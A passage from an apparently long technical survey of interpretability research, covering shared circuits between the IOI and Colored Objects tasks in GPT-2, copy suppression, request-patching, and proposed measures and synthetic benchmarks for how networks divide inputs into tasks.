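The 78% depends on the threshold, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to quantify overlap. For comparison, they traced two less similar tasks in the same model. The IOI circuit contained only 3 of the 18 components used for completing a range of years and 4 of the 16 used for naming a country's capital. These shares include MLP layers and are fractions of one circuit's size, so they aren't directly comparable to the 78%, but they suggest that two arbitrary tasks would overlap much less.

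Later work makes overlap look less informative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five newer models. When they used EAP-IG and treated whole heads and MLP layers as components, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. The choice of attribution method also changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit, while circuits found for the same task with EAP-IG and a second attribution method had an overlap of only 0.23.

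The apparent overlap also depends on the size of the components, since large ones can make different tasks look alike and small ones can make examples of the same task look different. The tasks mostly shared MLP layers, which Merullo and colleagues had left out when they compared IOI with Colored Objects. When Li and Subramani divided the MLP layers into individual neurons, ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another task's. But the examples of a single task then had little in common: the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

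### Changing four heads

An intervention by Merullo and colleagues gives better evidence than the overlap. On Colored Objects prompts, the three inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so they don't help the movers choose. The negative mover mostly attends to the first token, which usually means a head is doing nothing. The researchers forced all four heads to attend from the last position to the two wrong colours, with half the attention on each. If these heads work as they do in IOI, this should make the model reject them. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and no right answer became wrong.

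The rise in accuracy isn't very good evidence by itself, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong before they could make the heads attend to them. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers should help on almost any task. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, but one of them also affects the logits directly.

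The effects on the mover heads, which the researchers hadn't altered, are more telling, and they match what the account of IOI predicts. These heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose slightly, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

Overlap shows only that the same heads are important in both tasks, possibly for different reasons. The intervention tests a connection between heads. Merullo and colleagues predicted what would happen in questions about colours from an account of how one group of heads affects another in sentences about names. The prediction could have failed, for example if the movers responded to inhibition only when the candidates were names.

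Still, the intervention shows what the heads can do on Colored Objects, which isn't what they normally do. Without the intervention, the inhibition heads made the model's answers slightly worse. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about the object in question reaches the last position too late for these heads to use it.

Tasks may also share fewer heads in larger models. The ten most important heads for each task had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL, four movers and one negative mover, did the same job on Colored Objects prompts, though they weren't among the ten most important there. Larger models may have more heads that can do a given job. If so, comparing lists of the most important heads would miss much of what two tasks have in common.

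### A head with a misleading label

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the Negative Name Movers, which attend to the correct name on IOI prompts and lower its logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and found that the head attends to words of all kinds and lowers their logits.

The head's behaviour is called copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. The mechanism isn't specific to names or indirect objects, but it also applies to IOI prompts. There, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so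 the head lowers its logit.

The head's weights support the account. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would do if it attended to each token in the vocabulary on its own. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They did a similar calculation for attention and found that, for 95.7% of tokens, the head attended to the token most strongly when the model was predicting it.

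To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does and checked how much the model's predictions changed. At each position, they let the head pass on information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. For each of these tokens, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit, and they replaced the rest with averages.

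They then compared predictions using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Let $\bar D_{CS}$ be the average divergence from the normal model when the head can only suppress copying, and $\bar D_{MA}$ the average divergence when its whole direct effect on the output is mean-ablated. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{CS}}{\bar D_{MA}} = 76.9\%.$$

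A head restricted to copy suppression thus causes less than a quarter of the disturbance that comes from removing the head's direct effect.

Several of the paper's own checks make the figure less impressive. Many other heads in the last layers scored above 50% on the same test, though none scored as high as head 10.7. Measuring the effect by the size of the change in loss on each token, instead of by KL divergence, gave 45%. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention to each token using only how strongly the model was predicting that token. This recovered 25%, or 61% after they allowed for related words, such as singulars and plurals, and fitted a correction for each token. Copy suppression is probably the head's main job, but either the head does other things too or this simple description of copy suppression is incomplete.

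"Negative Name Mover" correctly describes what the head does on IOI prompts, but it is a poor description of the head overall because it suggests that the head handles names and works against the right answer. In IOI, the word that earlier heads copy is nearly always correct, so suppressing it nearly always looks harmful. In ordinary text, copying is often a mistake, and the head lowers the model's loss on average. A researcher couldn't have found this out from IOI sentences alone.

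The new description also connects behaviours that researchers had named separately. Head 10.7 ranks first in GPT-2 small both for copy suppression on IOI and for "anti-induction", lowering the logit of the next token in a repeated random sequence. The description also helps explain the backup behaviour in IOI. Without the Name Movers, nothing predicts "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the later heads' compensation to the two negative heads. Part of what looks like a backup system for IOI is therefore a general mechanism suppressing the answer less.

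### Moving a question from one prompt to another

Tasks can also share an organisation without sharing heads. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied retrieval, where a prompt contains some context and a request for one item in it. They wrote 15 retrieval tasks in six domains, including translation, code and questions about stories, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

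Suppose one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. A second prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. Variengien and Winsor ran the model on the Valencia prompt and saved the last token's residual stream at some layer. They then ran the model on the Paris prompt and replaced the last token's residual stream at the same layer with the saved one. The later layers could still attend to everything earlier in the Paris prompt.

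The model's output depends on what the saved vector contained. If it held nothing useful yet, the model outputs "Bob", as it would have anyway. If it already held the answer to the first prompt, the model outputs "Valencia". If it held the question but not the answer, the model retrieves a city from the new story and outputs "Paris", which neither prompt alone would produce.

In Pythia-2.8b, overwriting before layer 13 had no effect, and overwriting after layer 27 mostly gave the first prompt's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. Request-patching also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the saved vector probably represents what the question asks for and not just its wording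 or position.

They tried this on all 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of them, the probability of the combined answer was at least 70% of the model's normal probability for a correct answer. So at the last token, the middle layers usually identify the request in the prompt, and later layers retrieve the answer from the context. The main exception was large models continuing abstract patterns.

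This is strong evidence that many retrieval tasks divide the work in the same way, but not that they use one mechanism, because both prompts always came from the same task. Variengien and Winsor didn't put a request for a variable in some code into a prompt about a story. They also found that which heads fetch the answer depends on superficial details. In Pythia-2.8b, some heads contribute directly to the answer to "What is the city of the story?" only when the answer is a particular city. Head 22.9, for example, does so only for Cusco. A question about Cusco and a question about Valencia therefore look like the same task when we compare layers, but not quite when we compare heads.

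Heads can be more general than this. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) covers tasks in which a model picks the list items that fit a description. A vector for the description, taken from certain heads on one prompt, still worked on prompts that used another language or list format, or that reversed the order of the question and the list.

### Transformers trained only on IOI

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit may be built from general parts because those parts are also useful for other text. That explanation would not apply to a network trained only on IOI. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of the task. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a marker at which the model must give the other name. With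 six names, there are 60 possible inputs.

A model with one layer, one head and no MLP gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads, it was always right. Let $c$ and $w$ be the vectors for the correct and the wrong name. At the last position, one head writes something close to $c + w$ and the other something close to $c - w$. Adding them gives

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c,$$

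so the wrong name cancels out. The match is only approximate, since the second head's output also points partly along $c + w$. In GPT-2 small, heads in later layers use what earlier ones wrote, but here both heads read the input directly and the model adds their outputs.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because the models must do many tasks at once. That would fit the general role of head 10.7 and the shared heads in GPT-2 Medium. But comparing the tiny model with GPT-2 small isn't a controlled test of this idea. The names are always in the same positions in the tiny model's inputs, and the model never has to tell names from other words and was trained on all 60 inputs. Comparing its two heads with the 26 in GPT-2 small's published circuit also exaggerates the difference, since another criterion leaves only three. A better test would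 train identical networks, some on IOI alone and some on IOI mixed with other tasks, and compare their circuits.

Even so, the tiny transformer is a useful reference case. It uses its heads only for IOI, so IOI is a separate task by construction.

### Shared subroutines

IOI and Colored Objects could be separate tasks for GPT-2 Medium even though they share most of their heads, just as a payroll program and a chess program are different programs even if both call the same sorting routine. Both tasks use routines for detecting repetition and for copying, but they use repetition in opposite ways, since IOI requires the name that wasn't repeated and Colored Objects requires the colour of the repeated object.

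Alternatively, GPT-2 Medium may have one program for choosing among candidates, which it runs on different data, such as names or colours. Overlap between circuits is compatible with both interpretations.

Sometimes the components that two tasks share may only produce the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem about its own comparison of symbolic and natural-language questions. Both kinds of question have yes-or-no answers, so heads that work for both might weigh the evidence or might only turn a conclusion into "yes" or "no". IOI and Colored Objects have a similar problem, since both end with the model copying a word from the prompt. Some of the same mover heads also help GPT-2 Medium name capital cities, where the answer isn't in the prompt.

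Two tasks may also share a head that does different things in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two styles of prompt for the same task shared an average of 73% of the heads in one class, and that these heads produced the same outputs in both styles. When different tasks shared a head, its outputs often differed. Different sets of heads can also have a part in common. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) concerns heads behind a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches with different kinds of relation found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a component that also worked for other kinds of relation.

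Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested more directly whether shared heads change their role. Each prompt states whether A connects to B, B to C, and A to C. One instruction asks whether there is a path from A through B to C, and another asks whether A connects directly to C. The facts and the possible answers are the same under both instructions. They slightly changed the output of one head and measured the response later in the network. In the model Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same change to the earliest of three chosen heads affected the last one more than twice as much under the direct-connection instruction as under the path instruction. The pattern of effects also changed with the instruction in the other four models.

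In a second experiment, the researchers left the written instruction unchanged and edited an early activation so that the model read the second fact instead of the first. The same later heads then responded mainly to the second fact. A single program for reading facts would also behave this way if it were directed to a different fact, so the result does not show that the heads changed roles. Evidence for two programs would have to show that the connection between heads changes, not just the information passing through it.

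Mohapatra and Bassett's last comparison comes closer to this. For each prompt, they estimated how one head responds to changes in an earlier head, with and without the edit, and used the estimates to predict the later head's response to a new change. In Gemma-2-9B, predicting with the estimate from the matching condition gave a squared error 53.6% lower than predicting with the average of the two estimates. In Qwen3-14B, the error was only 5.0% lower. By this measure, the edit changed the connection considerably in Gemma but only a little in Qwen, although it switched which fact each model read.

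### Telling one task from two

Disabling components selectively would help to show whether IOI and Colored Objects are one task or two tasks that share a subroutine. If they are one task, it should be hard to impair performance on one without impairing the other, except by disabling heads that only process the different wording. If they are two, each should depend on some component that the other doesn't need. Blocking the content gatherer heads reduces the network to guessing on Colored Objects. If blocking the same heads left IOI intact, and removing the inhibition heads damaged only IOI, that would be evidence for two tasks.

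One could also take a signal that the model produced on an IOI prompt and insert it into a Colored Objects prompt, much as Variengien and Winsor do within a task. This would be more informative than the artificial inhibition signal that Merullo and colleagues gave the movers by fixing where other heads attended. If the exchange works only for signals entering the movers, the tasks share the copying step, but if it works for signals at every stage, it is hard to say what makes them two tasks.

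The test should include prompts that require a different form of answer, such as a letter assigned to each candidate instead of the name or the colour. If the circuits then have little in common, the original overlap came mostly from copying the answer. The test should also include unrelated tasks, because a component that the model uses on nearly all text gives no reason to group any two tasks in particular. Head 10.7 is probably such a component.

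On the present evidence, IOI and Colored Objects look more like two tasks with shared parts, at least in GPT-2 Medium. The middle steps differ, and the inhibition heads don't help on Colored Objects unless someone intervenes. This doesn't make IOI a natural unit, however, because most of the heads whose wider role researchers have examined also do something outside IOI. If anything is specific to IOI, it is probably the way the heads work together. The same combination might appear whenever the model has to choose the one candidate that hasn't been repeated, whether among names, cities or variables in a program. In that case the network's task would be this more general choice, and researchers would have to look well beyond sentences about giving to find its limits.

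## What a network's own tasks would be, and how to measure their similarity

To search for a network's own tasks, researchers need to decide what makes two inputs belong to the same task and how to measure the similarity between tasks. When Sharkey and colleagues suggested learning the task decomposition, they cited a short post on the forum LessWrong, *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* (2024), by Kaarel Hänni, Rio Popper and Jake Mendel. The post describes a possible structure for a network's tasks and lists twelve ways to measure how similar two tasks are. It contains no experiments, and Hänni and colleagues say they spent little time on it, so its suggestions are hypotheses to test.

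### Circuits and a classifier

Hänni and colleagues picture a network's computation as a collection of simple circuits, each for a specific task, plus one or more classifiers that determine which circuits run on a given input. The published IOI circuit would then be one of the simple circuits, and something else in GPT-2 small would have to detect the sentences on which it should run.

In the simplest version, one classifier examines every input and selects a single circuit. Hänni and colleagues think this is unlikely. They expect tasks to share computation to different degrees and propose arranging them in a tree, where tasks that share more computation are closer together.

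A tree like this would show how deeply developers could remove a dangerous capability without harming useful ones. Designing vaccines and designing bioweapons probably require much of the same learning, with a fork near the end. Developers could remove what the network learned about bioweapon design after the fork, but going further back would harm vaccine design, so a later fork would mean a shallower removal. They could measure the depth of removal by how much fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) it takes to bring the capability back. Hänni and colleagues also caution that a system that can do research might rediscover what its developers had removed, and that preventing this could require removing its general reasoning too.

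A tree can show that IOI and Colored Objects share a lot in GPT-2 Medium, but not that their computations split in the middle and then rejoin. A reader commenting on the post raises a related doubt about whether there is any sharp distinction between classifying a task and carrying it out.

### Partitions, overlaps and hierarchies

In a partition, each input belongs to exactly one group. Groups can also overlap, so that one input belongs to several, or form a hierarchy, in which large groups contain smaller ones. Researchers have to consider all three possibilities, because an algorithm designed to produce a partition will do so even if the network's own groups don't form one. Artificial problems help because the researcher knows the structure of the data in advance.

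*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces multitask sparse parity, a problem whose subtasks partition the inputs. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few bits are control bits. Exactly one of them is 1, and its position identifies the subtask. The rest are task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed subset of the task bits, and the right answer is the parity of that subset, which is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number.

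Suppose there are three control bits and eight task bits. Subtask 1 uses task bits 1, 4 and 6, and subtask 2 uses task bits 2, 4 and 7.

| Input | Control bits | Task bits | Bits that matter | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 10110010 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Y | 010 | 10110010 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Z | 100 | 01001101 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

X and Y differ in only two positions and have the same answer, but they belong to different subtasks. X and Z belong to the same subtask, even though their answers and all their task bits differ. A good measure of shared computation should therefore group X with Z.

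In their main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, each with 3 of 100 task bits. About 91% of pairs of random subsets of this size share no bits. Small networks with one hidden layer learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks.

The tokens of ordinary text seem to divide less cleanly into separate groups. Michaud and colleagues hypothesise that networks learn indivisible units of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A prediction is monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. When they compared Pythia language models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than just one. If each improvement came from a new quantum, most predictions would be polygenic, and each token would belong to several groups.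 But Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement might instead be gradual, with no separate units behind it.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) offers a test case for overlapping groups, in which more than one control bit can be 1. If two control bits are 1, the answer is the parity of all the task bits that belong to either of their subsets. When the two subsets have three bits each and share none, a network can compute each subset's parity and add the results, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Such an input then uses the mechanisms of both subtasks. But the network could instead learn the parity of all six bits as a separate task, and the combined inputs would then form their own group. The rule that generates the answers doesn't determine which method a trained network learns.

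Hänni and colleagues suggest creating a hierarchy with subtasks that share the first steps of a computation and then diverge. In their version of this test, which uses Boolean circuits, the distances between the subtasks are also known.

### Circuits that always run

A network may not need a classifier. In an alternative that Hänni and colleagues describe in a footnote, many circuits run on every input. Most of them contribute nothing because the input lacks what they respond to, and the network combines the outputs of the rest.

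Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, the copy suppression head, fits this picture fairly well. If earlier layers aren't predicting a word that already appears in the text, the head has little to suppress. It can act without the network first identifying the sentence as IOI.

The control bits in multitask sparse parity specify the subtask, but a network could still solve the subtasks in different ways. One network could use the control bits to activate only the neurons for the relevant parity. Another could compute every parity on every input and use the control bits at the end to select the answer. Both would be equally accurate, but the second would share much more computation between subtasks.

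The IOI experiments can't show which of these pictures is right. Wang and colleagues averaged each component's output over three-name sentences, so mean ablation has no effect on a component whose output is the same on those sentences as on the IOI sentences.

For example, suppose two networks each have a component G that outputs 1 on any sentence built from the templates and 0 on nearly all other text. Each also has a component R that outputs 4 on IOI sentences, in favour of the right name, and averages 0 on three-name sentences. The first network uses G as a classifier, so its logit difference is G × R, while nothing in the second network uses G, so its logit difference is R.

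| Intervention on an IOI sentence | Network with a classifier | Network without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Replace R with its average over three-name sentences | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Replace G with its average over three-name sentences | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Replace G with its average over varied text, say 0.01 | 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 | 4 |

The first three rows are the same for both networks. In each case a researcher would conclude that the circuit consists of R alone, and that circuit would be perfectly faithful. But in one network R has no effect without G. Hänni and colleagues note that a real classifier could be more complex than the circuit Wang and colleagues found.

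Using three-name sentences makes the blind spot smaller. The method could then detect a classifier that responds only to a repeated name, because that classifier would give different outputs on the two kinds of sentence. The method would still miss a classifier that recognises sentences about people in which a name comes next.

Replacing an activation with its value on another prompt from the same dataset has the same limitation. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of moving activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy to one about the capital of France. The change from "Paris" to "Rome" identifies the activations that distinguish the countries, but not those that make the answer a city, since both prompts require one.

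The last row of the table suggests using more varied reference text, but the result would still be ambiguous. G might carry something that every circuit needs, such as position information, so removing it would also do damage. Better evidence would come from inserting the suspected classifier's output into a different kind of prompt and checking whether a whole circuit starts to operate.

Variengien and Winsor's request-patching comes close to this, but the signal they moved may change only what a single circuit retrieves, not which circuit runs.

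### Twelve measures of similarity

Hänni and colleagues don't expect their measures to give meaningful numbers in isolation. A similarity of 0.08 between two inputs, for example, is informative only when compared with the similarities of other pairs. They also warn that any of the measures might fail to capture a reasonable kind of similarity.

Some measures can compare two single inputs, while others need someone to choose a dataset for each task. With a measure for single inputs, researchers can compare every pair and use a clustering algorithm to find groups that nobody proposed.

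| What researchers inspect | Measures that work on single inputs | Measures that need datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Activation distance, overlap of experts | Probe transfer, steering transfer |
| Learning | Influence overlap | Fine-tuning, prompting and pre-training transfer |
| Weights | Gradient similarity, update relevance, ablation profiles | Overlap of grafted parameters |

Dataset measures might still help find a network's tasks. Hänni and colleagues suggest trying many possible groupings and keeping one with small distances within groups and large distances between them, though they don't develop the idea in detail.

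#### Activations

The simplest measure takes the average activation vector at some layer for each task, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, and calculates

$$d(A,B) = \lVert \bar a - \bar b \rVert.$$

For single inputs, we compare their activation vectors directly instead of comparing averages. The distance can be small because the inputs look alike, even if the network processes them differently. At an early layer, the activations for X and Y above might be very close because the strings are nearly identical. Averaging can also hide differences. If task A gives the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and task B gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), both averages are zero and so is the distance. Hänni and colleagues suggest that one could instead compare the directions in which activations vary, which would separate these two tasks.

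Probe transfer tests whether the network represents a concept the same way in both tasks. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. Researchers might train one to distinguish true from false English sentences, then test it on Spanish ones. If it works, the network may represent truth similarly in both languages. But a probe may detect something that only correlates with truth. If the true sentences in both datasets happened to be shorter, a probe that detected length would transfer just as well. The network also may not use the information that a probe finds.

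Researchers add a steering vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Hänni and colleagues give the example of a vector that makes a model more cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. To measure steering transfer, researchers would add the same vector during another task and see how the model's behaviour changed. The result could mislead if the vector only made the word "cooperate" more likely, since it would then affect any game that used the word.

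Overlap of experts applies only to networks that send inputs through different subnetworks, and it compares the routes that two inputs take.

#### Learning

Fine-tuning transfer measures how much learning task A helps with task B. Researchers train the network on A, then briefly on B, and compare it with a copy that they trained on B for the same total number of steps. Let $L(B\mid\varnothing)$ be the loss on B before any of this training, $L(B\mid A,B_s)$ the loss after training on A and then on a small set $B_s$ from B, and $L(B\mid B,B_s)$ the loss after training on B throughout. The distance is

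$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{L(B\mid\varnothing)-L(B\mid A,B_s)}{L(B\mid\varnothing)-L(B\mid B,B_s)}.$$

If these losses are 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the distance is 1 − 1.5/2.0 = 0.25. However, the formula wrongly includes in A's contribution whatever the network learns from the small set. If that set alone would reduce the loss from 3.0 to 2.0, a useless task A would have a distance of only 0.5. Measuring the improvement from 2.0 instead of 3.0 would correct this.

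A harder problem is that learning one task can help with many others, so a broad training task could appear close to almost every other task. *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks* (2023) reports that training a network on one task produced surprising progress even on tasks that seemed dissimilar, especially when the training task had diverse classes.

Prompting transfer replaces fine-tuning with examples in the prompt, and measures whether examples of A improve accuracy on B. However, the examples might help only by showing the answer format. Pre-training transfer measures how much worse the network would be at B if its original training data had not included A. This is a more thorough test, but it requires retraining large models, and removing A might also remove text that helps the network learn B for unrelated reasons.

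To measure influence overlap, researchers estimate how much each training example affected the network's output for a given input or task. They collect these estimates in a vector and compare it with the vectors for other inputs or tasks. Two questions about Einstein, one about his birthplace and one about his age in a given year, might have similar vectors because they depend on the same biographies, even if the network looks up one answer and calculates the other.

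#### Weights

Gradient similarity, which Hänni and colleagues take from Michaud and colleagues, compares the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on each input. If two inputs use the same part of the network, their gradients may be large and similar for the weights in that part. With $\theta$ as the angle between the gradients, in radians, the similarity is

$$s(A,B)=1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

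It is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite gradients. (The post labels it as a distance, but higher values mean greater similarity.)

Gradients depend on the right answer as well as on the computation, so one mechanism can look like two. Suppose the text "The coin came up" is followed by "heads" in one document and "tails" in another, and the model gives each word a probability of one half. The model does the same computation both times, but the gradients are opposite, so the similarity is 0, lower than for two unrelated inputs. Michaud and colleagues avoided cases like this in their clustering by using only tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly.

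Update relevance is a related measure. Researchers adjust the weights to reduce the loss on one input, then measure how much the activations or output change on another. A large change may mean only that the update affected weights that nearly every input uses.

To find grafted parameters, researchers fine-tune a network on a task, then look for a very small set of weights in the original network that recovers as much performance as possible when replaced with their fine-tuned values. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the sets for two tasks, the distance is $|S_A\setminus S_B|/|S_A|$, the proportion of A's set that isn't in B's. Two sets of 1,000 weights with 250 in common would have a distance of 0.75. But if many small sets work equally well, two searches for the same task might also share only 250 weights. Researchers should first measure the distance between searches for the same task, and count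 only distances between tasks that are clearly larger.

An ablation profile records how much the network's performance changes when researchers ablate each component in turn. For profiles $v_A$ and $v_B$, the distance is

$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{v_A\cdot v_B}{\lVert v_A\rVert\,\lVert v_B\rVert}.$$

A component that the network needs for nearly everything can dominate this measure. The distance between the profiles (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is only 0.01, but it is 1 without the first component. GPT-2 small's first MLP layer could have this effect, since IOI depends heavily on it. Ablation profiles also have the same blind spot as mean ablation if researchers take replacement values from the same narrow dataset.

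### A test with known distances

These errors would be easier to find in a network whose tasks are known distances apart. Hänni and colleagues propose extending multitask sparse parity for this purpose. The control bits still identify the subtask, but each subtask is now a small Boolean circuit, which applies layers of operations such as AND and XOR to zeros and ones.

Suppose each circuit has three layers, with two options for each layer: $f_0$ or $f_1$, then $g_0$ or $g_1$, then $h_0$ or $h_1$. Three digits identify each of the eight subtasks. Subtask 011, for instance, is

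$$x\mapsto h_1(g_1(f_0(x))).$$

The true distance between two subtasks can be the number of digits that differ (the Hamming distance). In another version, the options branch. There are two first layers, each with its own two second layers, and each of those has its own two third layers, for a total of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different layers instead of 6. Two subtasks can share only their initial layers, so the number they share measures their closeness in the tree.

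| Subtask compared with 011 | Hamming distance, when subtasks choose from the same layers | Initial layers in common, when the options branch |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | 1 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 |

Subtask 111 is among the closest to 011 in one version and among the furthest from it in the other. A measure that always groups inputs by their early processing could do well in the branching version and badly in the other. Running both versions would therefore help show what kind of sharing each measure detects.

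To run the test, researchers would train a network until it solved all eight subtasks, rank the 28 pairs by each measure, and compare each ranking with the true one. Hänni and colleagues recommend making the subtasks equally frequent, which they are not in the original problem. Otherwise, a measure might group rare subtasks together just because the network had not learned them well.

They also propose two simpler versions. In one, each subtask computes the parity of each of two subsets of bits and combines the results with AND, and two subtasks are close if they share a subset. In the other, each subtask is the parity of a single subset, and closeness is the number of bits two subsets share. The single-parity version seems weaker, since a shared bit doesn't guarantee shared computation. For example, a subtask on bits 1, 4 and 6 and another on bits 2, 4 and 7 both read bit 4 but needn't share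 any intermediate result.

A measure could be right even if it disagreed with the known distances, because the network might have learned eight separate solutions instead of reusing the layers, or because the layers might simplify when combined. If they used only XOR, for example, a network could replace any series of them with a single layer. To rule out these possibilities, researchers could build the network by hand or compile it from a program, so that they knew its mechanism as well as the structure of its data. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such networks for testing interpretability methods in general.

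No one seems to have published a comparison of the twelve measures on this test, so they remain largely untested against known distances. Later researchers have used multitask sparse parity for other purposes. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses it to study how skills appear during training and with scale. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) examines how the training algorithm's settings affect the rate of improvement. *On the creation of narrow AI* uses its version of the task, which has several control bits, to study the order of training examples and the removal of parts of a network.

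### Searching for tasks that networks can learn

Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, also search for tasks without relying on human categories, but they define a task differently, as any way of labelling a set of images with zeros and ones. They fix the type of network and the training procedure, then look for labellings on which such networks generalise.

They measure this by training two networks on the same labelled images from different random starting points. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the resulting weights and $f(x;w)$ is a network's predicted label for a new image $x$, the agreement score of a labelling $\tau$ is

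$$AS(\tau)=\Pr\big[f(x;w_1)=f(x;w_2)\big].$$

The score shows whether different networks learn the same rule from the training labels, and it doesn't require correct labels for the new images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, random labels scored near 0.5, the chance level, while labellings that divided the ten classes into two sets of five scored much higher.

To search for other labellings, Atanov and colleagues used another network to assign the labels. They trained two fresh networks on those labels for 50 steps, calculated how changing the labelling network would affect the agreement between the two, and adjusted it to increase that agreement. They penalized similarity between labellings to keep the search from finding the same one repeatedly. They measured the similarity of two labellings as the share of images with matching labels, after swapping zeros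 and ones in one of them if that gave a better match, so the minimum was 0.5. A set of 32 labellings found this way had an average similarity of 0.51.

Some of these labellings seemed to follow colour, for example by separating blue sky or water from orange. Most of the human labellings had no close match among these labellings. When given features from a model trained to ignore changes in colour, the labelling network produced labellings closer to human categories such as vehicles.

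A labelling can also be easy for a network and almost invisible to a person. Atanov and colleagues labelled each image by whether the green value of one particular pixel was above a threshold. This labelling had an agreement score of about 0.98, and a trained network reached 96% accuracy on new images. Its accuracy barely changed when they replaced all the other pixels with noise, but fell to chance when they randomised that one pixel.

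This search finds rules that new networks of a given type could learn, whereas a task decomposition groups inputs by the computation in one trained network, such as GPT-2 small. A network trained to recognise animals may never use the green pixel, even though another network of the same design can easily learn a rule based on it. Two networks could also agree on every label but compute the labels by different mechanisms.

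The two questions are closest when two rules fit the same training data. Atanov and colleagues chose training images on which a human labelling and a discovered one agreed, and test images on which they disagreed. On the test images, the networks mostly followed the discovered labelling. In a version with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy was 78% with a random split and 41% with the chosen split. Across pairs of labellings, networks tended to follow the one with the higher agreement score. Someone who saw only the training labels would have described the task by the human categories and been wrong about the rule the networks had learned.

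## Partitions visible in the forward pass: linear regions and expert routing

Most of the measures that Hänni and colleagues list give a degree of similarity, which researchers must still convert into groups. Some networks also divide their inputs in a way that researchers can record during the forward pass, the computation from input to output. In a network of ReLU units, each unit is either on or off for a given input. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Grouping inputs by their on/off patterns, or tokens by the sub-networks they pass through, requires no distance measure or threshold, but the resulting groups may not be tasks.

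### Two units and four regions

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has two such units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1+2h_2.$$

When both units are on, the output is $(x_1+x_2-1)+2(x_1-x_2)=3x_1-x_2-1$. When a unit is off, its term disappears.

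| Units on | Code | Output formula | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | $3x_1-x_2-1$ | (2, 1) | 4 |
| First only | 10 | $x_1+x_2-1$ | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Second only | 01 | $2x_1-2x_2$ | (0, −1) | 2 |
| Neither | 00 | 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The network is linear (plus a constant) within each of the four regions, but not as a whole. The borders are the lines $x_1+x_2=1$ and $x_1=x_2$, where a unit switches on or off. The network computes the same output for (1, 2) and (0, −1) using different formulas, so the code contains information about the computation that the output doesn't.

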